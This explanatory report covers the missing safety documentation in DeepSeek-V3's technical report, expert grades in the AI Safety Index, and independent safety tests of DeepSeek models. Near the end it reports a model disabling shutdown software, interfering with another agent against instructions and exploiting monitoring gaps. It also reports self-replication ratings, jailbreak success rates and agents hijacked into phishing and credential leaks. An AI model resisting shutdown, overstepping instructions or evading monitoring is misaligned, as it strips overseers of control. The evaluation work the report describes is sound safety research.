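# The Missing Safety Documentation in the DeepSeek-V3 Report and How Critics Judged It

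## What the DeepSeek-V3 report says about safety and what it leaves out

The Chinese company DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released the large language model DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. It reported a low training cost and benchmark scores close to those of the leading closed models of the time. V3 became the basis of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), brought the company to prominence early in 2025.

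DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and uses 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). DeepSeek published these parameters as open weights, so anyone can download them, run the model and alter it outside the company's control. A company that hosts a model can add guardrails, which are filters that check requests and answers, and can tighten them after launch. Downloaded weights do not include these filters. People who run V3 on their own machines therefore have only the model's trained behaviour, and need DeepSeek's safety documentation or their own tests to learn what that behaviour is.

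DeepSeek-V3 came with a 53-page paper, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024), but no system card or safety framework. A technical report explains how a developer built a model and how the model scores on benchmarks. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a model and reports its safety tests, known risks and safeguards. System cards often include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some developers also publish a safety framework, a policy saying which severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level of risk.

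The DeepSeek-V3 report shows only what DeepSeek documented, so readers can't tell from it what the company may have done without publishing it. It also gives very little information about how safe the model was, which has to be measured by testing. In the years after V3's release, expert panels of the Future of Life Institute graded the company, outside researchers tested its models, and DeepSeek published its own safety documents. The V3 report therefore doesn't reflect the company's current documentation.

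### Training data and fine-tuning

The report has six numbered sections (introduction, architecture, infrastructure, pre-training, post-training and conclusion) and three appendices. No heading mentions safety, risk or misuse, although several sections cover stages of development for which other companies describe safety work.

During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and a developer can remove material such as personal data or instructions for making weapons. In its section on data construction, DeepSeek describes a corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code than its previous model had and more languages besides English and Chinese. It also describes removing redundant text, packing documents into training sequences, training the model to fill in the missing middle of a passage, and using a new tokenizer.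 The section mentions no filter for harmful, illegal or personal content and does not name the sources of the text. A later audit, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, found that DeepSeek had not disclosed even the name of its web crawler. Someone had asked for it in one of the company's public code repositories and received no reply.

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. It generated the answers for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles with the help of an internal R1 model. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked their accuracy. The report does not list harmful requests as a category of examples. V3 may still have learned refusals from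 V2.5's answers, if they contained any, but this is a guess.

Reinforcement learning came next. In this step the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the better ones. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes a group of G answers to each prompt and a rule or a reward model gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

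Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

This training step makes an answer more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. It teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests only if the prompts include such requests and the reward favours refusal. DeepSeek lists coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering as examples of its prompts. It does not mention dangerous requests or publish the criteria by which the reward model scored open-ended answers.

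Two remarks in the same part concern reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task as intended. DeepSeek prefers fixed rules where possible, such as checking a mathematical answer against the known solution or running code against test cases, because rules are hard to manipulate. For other questions, it trained the reward model on preference data that include the reasoning behind each reward. DeepSeek writes that this "helps mitigate the risk of reward hacking in specific tasks." Alignment researchers count reward hacking among their problems, but DeepSeek treats it as a matter of reliable training and gives no figure for how often it happened.

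### Benchmarks and the "Safety" column

The report gives 32 benchmark results for the base model and 22 for the chat model, along with two tests in which GPT-4 Turbo compared open-ended answers. They cover general knowledge, reading, code, mathematics and Chinese. None measures whether V3 refuses harmful requests or how well it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it learned to refuse. The report also includes no tests for social bias or dangerous capabilities.

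A few of the scores bear on risk indirectly. V3 correctly answered 59.1 per cent of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and solved 42.0 per cent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Misuse in biology or computer security would draw on similar skills, but neither score shows whether V3 would help an attacker more than existing tools and books do. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, DeepSeek reports only V3's accuracy (24.9 per cent), which it presents as a measure of knowledge. OpenAI (2024), in its *o1 System Card*, used the same benchmark to study hallucination, the invention of facts, and so reported o1's hallucination rate (44 per cent) as well as its accuracy (47 per cent).

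The DeepSeek-V3 report includes one score labeled "Safety", in a table of results on RewardBench, a benchmark for models that serve as judges. The judge is given a prompt and two answers, and the score measures how often it prefers the answer that the benchmark's makers marked as better. V3 scored 87.0 on safety, or 89.5 when DeepSeek took the majority of six votes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.1 in its October 2024 version and 81.6 in its June version. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 86.2 and 88.1.

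V3 judged answers about as well as the leading closed models, but it did not write those answers. A model can recognise a refusal as the better of two answers and still comply when a user makes the dangerous request directly, so the table doesn't show whether V3 itself would refuse.

The DeepSeek-V3 report comes closest to describing safety training when it discusses constitutional AI, a method that Yuntao Bai and colleagues published in 2022 and developed to make models harmless. In that method, a model assesses answers against a written list of principles, and its assessments replace some of the human ratings. DeepSeek followed this approach in training V3, using the model's own votes as feedback on questions that no rule can check. It reports "notable alignment effects" and better results in subjective evaluations, but gives no numbers. It also does not print the principles, so readers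 cannot tell whether they dealt with harm or only with style and helpfulness.

### Limitations, plans and contributors

Developers often acknowledge risks in a section on limitations, but the two limitations DeepSeek lists are both practical. First, running V3 efficiently takes a large installation, which may burden small teams. The smallest recommended unit for the text-generation stage has 320 graphics processors. Second, although V3 generates text more than twice as fast as its predecessor, DeepSeek sees room for more speed. It expects better hardware to resolve both limitations.

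The report then lists four research directions for DeepSeek: improving its model architectures, extending and improving its training data, strengthening its models' reasoning, and evaluating models in more varied ways. Only the last relates to safety, and only slightly. It responds to a concern that researchers who optimise for a fixed set of benchmarks may get a misleading picture of what a model can do. The same passage names artificial general intelligence as the company's ultimate goal but does not mention any risks from it.

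The report lists its contributors in three groups: research and engineering, data annotation, and "Business & Compliance", which has eighteen names. Some of these people may have reviewed the model, against Chinese regulations or in other ways, and the report would not necessarily mention such work. Other companies also leave some of their safety work unpublished. OpenAI states in the o1 card that government institutes in the United States and Britain tested a version of the model before deployment, but it omits their results. The absence of safety tests from the V3 report therefore does not prove that DeepSeek ran none.

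The report also does not refer readers to other documents for the missing safety material. It cites DeepSeek's earlier papers for architecture settings, the extension to long texts and benchmark methods, but never for safety practice.

### The repository page and the licence

People who download V3 are more likely to see its repository page than to read the paper. DeepSeek's page on the hosting site Hugging Face appears under a tab named "Model card", the site's usual label for such pages. It contains a summary of the architecture, download links, the benchmark tables, instructions for running the model with several software packages, and a note on licensing. It has no section on risks, intended uses or safeguards. It also omits the RewardBench table, which has a safety column, and the word "safety" does not appear on the page.

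The licensing note is the only part that bears on misuse. DeepSeek released the code under the permissive MIT License, while use of the model was "subject to" a separate model licence. The commit history (DeepSeek, 2024) shows that the licence file was part of the 26 December release. According to a post in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the licence for V2 and V3 is the DeepSeek License Agreement.

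Version 1.0 of that agreement, dated 23 October 2023, predates V3 and names no particular model (DeepSeek, 2023). In the preamble, DeepSeek acknowledges "concerns about potential misuses". An attachment forbids military use, the exploitation or harming of minors, verifiably false information meant to hurt others, harassment, several kinds of discrimination, and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. The list does not name biological weapons or cyberattacks, though a general ban on unlawful use would cover most such cases. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

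These terms assign responsibility to users and give them little information about the product. DeepSeek supplies the model "as is", holds users accountable for its output, and warns that it may contain personal information. The technical report's account of the data doesn't include that warning. The company reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", but it has no technical means of doing so once the weights run on someone else's computer. According to the preamble, the licence is "informed by the model card associated with the model", but the page that serves as V3's model card lists no risks.

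DeepSeek dropped even these restrictions for the improved V3 it released on 24 March 2025. SiliconANGLE reported that the new model came under the MIT License, which does not list forbidden uses. The file that would normally introduce the model was empty on the day of release.

### System cards from the same months

A technical paper on a language model does not need to include safety results if another document reports them. OpenAI published its o1 system card on 5 December 2024, three weeks before DeepSeek released V3. Anthropic covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two additions to an existing model card, dated 20 June and 22 October 2024. DeepSeek chose to compare V3 with models from both companies. Its benchmark tables include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it claims that V3 beats a preview version of o1 on one mathematics test.

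| Item | DeepSeek: V3 report | OpenAI: o1 system card | Anthropic: Claude 3 card with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of the model's own answers | None | Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination, bias | Results of safety testing |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | None | Yes | Yes, as "catastrophic risk assessments" |
| Safety framework | None mentioned | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
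| Outside testing before release | None mentioned | Red teaming; US and UK institutes | US and UK institutes |
| Number of parameters | 671 billion | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data and others that keep out explicit material, including sexual images of children. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1 gave safe answers 92 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for GPT-4o. Another test checked whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. An automatic monitor searched about 102,000 responses from the preview version for deception and flagged 0.17 per cent. OpenAI also reports some unfavourable results. In one test of whether a model obeys an instruction never to output a certain phrase, o1 scored 0.70 and the older GPT-4o 0.82.

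The card also connects test results to a deployment decision. OpenAI (2024) states on the accompanying page that it can deploy only models with a risk rating of "medium" or lower after safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, an article on the preview version, reports medium ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low ratings for cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. The V3 report contains no such rule or ratings, so readers cannot tell what finding, if any, would have stopped DeepSeek from releasing the weights.

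Anthropic spreads the safety material for its models over several documents. The *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) covers safety, effects on society and the catastrophic-risk assessments the company had committed to in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* updates the main evaluations and adds safety-test results for the newer model. The American standards agency NIST reported that the US and British AI safety institutes had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, in four domains that included biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model.

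A system card is still a developer's account of its own product, and the developer chooses most of the tests. DeepSeek was also far more open than OpenAI or Anthropic on other matters. Its report gives the model's size, the number of training tokens, the optimiser settings and the computing time (2.788 million GPU hours, which DeepSeek values at $5.576 million). Other engineers can learn from these details and partly copy the work. OpenAI's section on o1's data and training has none of those figures. The V3 report was an unusually informative engineering paper, but it left out the safety documentation that a hospital or a software company would want before putting the model in front of the public.

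### Which companies had a safety framework

It would be unfair to judge DeepSeek in December 2024 by practices that became common in the industry only later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dates the first published safety framework to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined afterwards. An August 2024 edition of METR's study covered three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 there were twelve, with the addition of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

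Part of that growth came after V3's release. Cohere's framework dates from February 2025 and xAI's draft from 20 February. Neither DeepSeek nor any other Chinese company is among the twelve. V3 was therefore released without the kind of framework that the three best-known Western laboratories already had, though many other developers were still writing theirs or had not begun.

The frameworks also differ in substance. According to METR, nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. Eight state conditions for halting a release, and seven for halting development. Only seven commit the company to testing in a way that brings out a model's full abilities, without which a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation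 of AI research, but Cohere's framework focuses mainly on risks to its business customers.

Meta is the closest parallel to DeepSeek on the list because it also releases its weights, and the V3 report lists Meta's Llama models among V3's open competitors. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and in it Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of risk it cannot reduce. A company can therefore release weights openly and still publish a safety framework, although open release changes which parts of the framework matter. Eleven of the twelve companies promise to protect their weights from theft, for example, which is irrelevant to a model that anyone may download. DeepSeek could not recall V3 after releasing it on 26 December 2024, so any test that might have changed the decision to publish had to happen before then, and the report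 records no such test.

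## How expert panels graded DeepSeek

The experts who graded DeepSeek judged the company as a whole, not the V3 report. Their grades appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its later editions, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The first Index came out in December 2024, the same month as V3, and the second edition added DeepSeek in July 2025. The company has since received an F, a D and another F.

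### How the Index works

For each edition, the institute's staff collect facts about the companies under a set of indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities. The summer 2025 edition had 33 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment covers the tests a company runs or commissions on its current flagship model. Current harms covers user privacy, the marking of AI-generated content, and the flagship model's results on safety benchmarks. Safety frameworks covers published policies on severe risks, and existential safety covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and accountability covers company structure and whistleblower protection. Information sharing covers what a company tells the public and governments about its models and their risks.

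The evidence comes from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that the Future of Life Institute sends to the companies. DeepSeek did not answer the survey for any of the three editions. The panel receives the evidence in grading sheets. In summer 2025 it had six members, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative there. Panellists grade the domains they know best from A+ to F against a written scale, and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute keeps individual grades confidential.

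It converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. It averages the panellists' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores. For DeepSeek in summer 2025, the calculation was:

(0 + 0.85 + 0 + 0 + 1.35 + 0) / 6 ≈ 0.37

All six domains count equally, and only one, current harms, depends mainly on how a model behaves. A company that publishes little can therefore get a low grade even if its models are safe. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. The grades are good evidence of what DeepSeek documented, but much weaker evidence of what it did privately.

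### The model behind the grades

In both 2025 editions, the Future of Life Institute assessed DeepSeek on R1 rather than V3. Its summer risk assessment sheet lists R1's 22-page technical report and notes that it has "No content on safety evaluations". For Anthropic, the sheet lists a 122-page model card with 36 pages on severe risks. DeepSeek's F was not based on the V3 report, but that report also lacks content on safety evaluations.

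The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December. The institute chose most of the companies from the ten highest-ranked models on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers, as of 8 October 2025. It still judged DeepSeek on R1, but judged OpenAI on GPT-5 and Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were only a few months old. This may have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage on benchmarks, but it also makes the two editions easier to compare, since both judged DeepSeek on the same model.

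### Why the grade rose in 2025

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F (0.00) | D (1.00) | +1.00 |
| Current harms | D (0.85) | D+ (1.67) | +0.82 |
| Safety frameworks | F (0.00) | F (0.55) | +0.55 |
| Existential safety | F (0.00) | F (0.00) | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | D+ (1.35) | D (1.14) | −0.21 |
| Information sharing | F (0.00) | C- (1.74) | +1.74 |
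| Overall | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | +0.65 |
| Rank | 7th of 7 | 7th of 8 | |

DeepSeek's summer grade for current harms is a D in the institute's summary table but a D- in its detailed findings. In winter, DeepSeek only narrowly received an overall D, as Alibaba Cloud received a D- with a score of 0.98.

DeepSeek's grade for risk assessment rose from F to D, although the grading sheets listed no new safety tests. The institute looked for dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws, and found none for either edition. The winter sheet does not mention the safety report that DeepSeek had published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. On the winter scale, a D meant "fragmented assessments" and an F meant no credible assessment, so an F seems to fit better. The panel gave the same score, 1.00, to Alibaba Cloud, which also had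 nothing recorded under any of the six indicators.

The grade for current harms improved even though R1's benchmark results barely changed. In both editions, R1 scored 0.87 out of 1 on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark and 0.62 on TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness. Its score on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies, fell from 0.53 to 0.48.

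The indicators had changed. The Future of Life Institute dropped two robustness tests that it could not repeat on newer models, including a jailbreak test by Cisco in which R1 had done very badly. It added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, on which R1 averaged 62.9 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.8 (lower is better). DeepSeek's watermark entry changed from "None found" to "Yes" because a new Chinese standard requires labels on AI-generated content. The institute cites this requirement but reports no check of DeepSeek's output.

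Information sharing, which grew from six indicators to ten, accounts for almost half of the overall rise. Three new indicators record whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments from the Seoul summit, and a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The fourth covers a company's role in shaping AI laws and replaced a similar indicator in the governance domain. DeepSeek is not obviously strong on any of the four, and the institute advised it to consider signing the European code.

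The panel commended DeepSeek for contributing to China's national AI safety standards and acknowledged that Chinese law requires companies to report incidents. The institute also noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks, but it highlighted no other progress at the company.

It may also have helped that Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined the panel, and that the grading sheets now summarised the relevant Chinese regulations for each domain. Between the two editions, the overall scores of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, rose by 0.65 and 0.50, while those of the five Western companies changed by between −0.06 and +0.32. Zhipu, which had renamed itself Z.ai, had become more open about its safety practices, which also contributed to its gain. For DeepSeek, the institute assessed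 the same model, recorded no new safety tests and again received no answer to its survey, so most of the gain probably came from changes in the Index.

DeepSeek still received Fs for safety frameworks and existential safety. On the summer scale, a company without a safety framework automatically received an F in that domain. DeepSeek still had none in winter, but its average was 0.55, so at least one panellist must have given it more than an F. Its average in existential safety was exactly zero, so every panellist who graded that domain gave it an F. The institute had found no strategy from DeepSeek, no plan for monitoring its own systems and no research on extreme risks.

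DeepSeek's open weights counted both for and against it. The summer panel criticised DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu for releasing the full weights of their best models, because anyone can remove the safety training by fine-tuning them. It also credited them with giving users the most private way to run a model, which is on their own machines. The institute also counts releasing weights as support for outside safety research, but two winter panellists asked whether releasing the weights of very capable models does more harm than good. The same arguments apply to V3.

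### Recommendations and the 2026 grade

In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that DeepSeek fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before the next release, do more risk assessment and publish the results in model cards, and publish a comprehensive safety framework. It presented these as steps that would take relatively modest effort. If DeepSeek had published only the framework and received the D+ that Meta and xAI got for theirs, its overall score would have been about 0.62, still an F.

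The Future of Life Institute's winter list of recommendations was longer. It asked DeepSeek for a "foundational" safety framework and a risk-assessment process that included system cards and basic model evaluations. It also recommended that DeepSeek adopt a whistleblowing policy, reward people for reporting flaws, improve its results on safety benchmarks, answer the survey and take part in international voluntary standards.

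DeepSeek's grade fell back to an F in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The company scored 0.47 and came eighth of nine, ahead of only the French company Mistral (0.33). The American company xAI also failed, with 0.65. DeepSeek received a D- for current harms and for information sharing, and an F in the other four domains. The method had changed again, though less than before. A panel of seven used 37 indicators, including new ones on companies' responses to safety incidents and on military use of their models.

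The institute faulted DeepSeek mainly for lacking a published safety framework, a clear governance structure and a whistleblowing channel. It attributed the rating DeepSeek did get largely to China's regulations rather than the company's own initiative. It also urged DeepSeek to do its own safety research, saying that relying on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the risks of highly advanced AI. The summary lists no progress by DeepSeek since the winter edition.

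Alibaba Cloud received the same three recommendations, word for word, but scored 0.87, a D-. The Future of Life Institute credited it with better benchmark results than expected and with disclosing more than its peers about how its models might act against their users' or makers' intentions. It gave Alibaba a C- for current harms. The lack of a framework therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek ranked below its Chinese competitors.

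The institute stopped collecting evidence for this edition on 3 June 2026, so none of the three grades reflects the systemic-risk policy that DeepSeek released six months later.

### The argument from Chinese regulation

The main objection to these grades is that the Index rewards habits more common in the West. The Future of Life Institute itself called its method "rather Western-centric" in summer 2025, writing that the Index emphasizes self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese companies also have less reason to regulate themselves because China already has binding rules for generative AI, and researchers may miss documents that are not in English.

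The objection has some merit. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment under government supervision and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering a service to the public. Regulators may also run their own tests during this process. DeepSeek may therefore have given officials safety information that it never published, and a scorecard based on public evidence would not reflect this.

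The winter edition was the institute's attempt to correct for this, and in it the panel praised several practices that Chinese law requires. The binding rules summarised by the Future of Life Institute cover the following:

- **Privacy:** providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, and must let users see, correct or delete their data.
- **Labels:** AI-generated content that could mislead people needs a visible mark, and every generated file must contain hidden data that identify its source.
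- **Incidents:** companies must report serious incidents to the authorities.

These duties fall on companies that provide a service. They do little about what someone does with downloaded weights.

None of these rules requires dangerous-capability evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute, as of November 2025 China had no binding national rule that explicitly addressed the severe risks of the most advanced models or set out how to assess them. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but it does not specify the risks and does not apply to R1, which falls under Zhejiang province.

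Other Chinese documents come closer, but they are voluntary or still in draft. A national standard on risk management lists loss of control and misuse in developing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as sources of risk. A draft standard in Shanghai lists dangerous abilities such as self-replication and helping to make biological weapons, but it requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. The draft security requirements that companies use to prepare for the government assessment contain 29 risks. A version from February 2024 also mentioned the severe risks of advanced models, but a later version removed that mention.

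Chinese regulation may therefore partly explain DeepSeek's low grades for governance and information sharing, but not the missing tests for dangerous capabilities, because the binding rules contain no substitute for them.

xAI and Meta, two of the five Western companies in the summer 2025 edition, had the same gap. Of the seven companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing of this kind. The Future of Life Institute found no model card for xAI's Grok 3, and xAI scored zero for risk assessment, the same as DeepSeek. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with weapons and cyberattacks but gave almost no details.

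Some Chinese companies also disclosed more than DeepSeek did. Zhipu, which was subject to the same national laws as DeepSeek, included a page on safety evaluations in its technical report and answered the survey for all three editions. For the winter edition, it told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers could publish their findings after a model's release without asking Zhipu's permission, which was more freedom than Anthropic or xAI allowed.

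How much credit a company deserves for obeying the law is debatable. The winter panel counted legally required practices in the companies' favour, while the institute's 2026 summary treats them as a sign that DeepSeek had done little on its own initiative. A label is equally useful to someone trying to recognise AI-generated images whether or not the law required it. But legal compliance is little evidence of how DeepSeek would handle a dangerous capability that no rule covers.

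### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks on 66 criteria. The Future of Life Institute shared these ratings with its panel in summer 2025. Anthropic scored highest, at 36 per cent, followed by OpenAI (34), Meta (26), Google DeepMind (22) and xAI (19). DeepSeek had no framework to rate. The other companies' low scores suggest that publishing a framework is only a first step.

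AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates how AI companies try to prevent catastrophic risks and keeps a list of their safety research. For the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute extended this list to November 2025 and added DeepSeek. The institute found no publications by DeepSeek on extreme risks, compared with 34 by Anthropic, 30 by Google DeepMind, 19 by OpenAI and two by Alibaba. The count leaves out model cards and research on improving capabilities. The Index uses both this list and SaferAI's work, so neither is fully independent confirmation of its grades.

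Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models in general, including how they build them. The V3 report's detailed account of architecture and training can earn DeepSeek credit on this index, but it adds almost nothing to the company's grade on the AI Safety Index.

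## What outside researchers found and said

Because DeepSeek published V3's weights, outsiders could run some of the safety tests missing from its report. Several groups have since tested the company's models independently. None of the best-known tests used the original V3, released in December 2024, so the evidence about it comes from closely related models.

The networking company Cisco tested R1 in January 2025. That summer, Shanghai AI Lab tested an update of V3 and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents September 2025 results from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) later evaluated V4 Pro, a model of the next generation. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes work by Fangcun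 AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University.

| Tester | DeepSeek models | Relation to the original V3 | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | Reasoning model built on V3 | Five, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| Shanghai AI Lab | V3-0324, R1-0528 | Later versions of V3 and R1 | 16, from six developers |
| CAISI, 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | V3.1 is a later version of V3 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
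| CAISI, 2026 | V4 Pro | Next generation | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Next generation | Earlier V4 models |

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

Cisco researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tested R1 on 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program searched automatically for a jailbreak for each prompt and found one for all 50. The researchers used R1's least random setting so that others could reproduce the results, and people helped verify the successes. The tests cost less than $50 in total.

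R1 had the worst score by a narrow margin. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that the other models gave way on between 26 per cent of the prompts, for OpenAI's o1, and 96 per cent, for a model Futurism identifies as Meta's Llama 3.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave way on 36 per cent, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. R1 and Llama differ by two of the 50 prompts, which is too few to rank them, while R1 and o1 differ by 37.

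Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its test can't establish that, because it did not compare versions of R1 trained in different ways. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, failed almost as often as R1, and the reasoning model o1 did best. DeepSeek may instead have done little safety training. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. Its post urges businesses to use third-party guardrails, and the company sells AI Defense, a product that uses a similar testing method.

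CAISI found a similar weakness eight months later. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. They also tested agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, which suggests that V3.1 did no better.

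CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's hosted service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. GPT-5 and Opus 4 can't be downloaded, so CAISI presumably reached them through their makers' services, where guardrails may have stopped some attacks. This makes the comparison a little unfair to DeepSeek's training, but it is still realistic for anyone choosing between a downloaded DeepSeek model and a hosted American one.

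The American government had an interest in the outcome too. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI also compared prices and counted answers that repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, neither of which measures resistance to misuse. Its jailbreak results deserve more trust than the politics around them might suggest, because they agree with Cisco's and others can repeat the tests on the public weights.

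### Dangerous capabilities

Shanghai AI Lab, which is backed by the Chinese state, tested V3-0324, the March 2025 update to V3, for dangerous capabilities as well as weak refusals. These were the tests closest to the original V3. The lab sorted models into zones by risk. Green models are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, yellow models need stronger protections and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend development or deployment of red models until they have reduced the risk.

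None of the 18 models reached the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. In one of the cyber tests, a model in an isolated system used standard security tools to try to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks, and wrote that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling.

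Some reasoning models also entered the yellow zone for self-replication, meaning they could copy themselves to another machine without human supervision. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the study highlighted V3-0324 and R1-0528 for this risk.

A yellow rating is awkward for an open-weight model because nobody can control its deployment after release. Shanghai AI Lab also tested the DeepSeek models through a hosted service, so its results don't cover copies altered to remove refusals. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the study in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, but none of the 13 models they tested came from DeepSeek.

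For V4 Pro, CAISI published results on capability and cost but none on jailbreaks or hijacking. It estimated capability with a method from exam statistics, in which the probability that model i solves task j is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. By this measure V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and close to GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek's own benchmark results had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some non-public ones, which makes its estimate harder for a developer to influence. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, it estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

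### Shutdown and monitoring

Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. That fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The model also exploited gaps in monitoring. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

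AsiaOne (2026), which carried the same story, adds that Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and received no money, free computing or special access from the company. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it may act differently in ordinary use. Reuters gives no results for other companies' models, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's results are unusual. Because V3 is two years older, the findings are also weak evidence of how it would behave.

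### What commentators objected to

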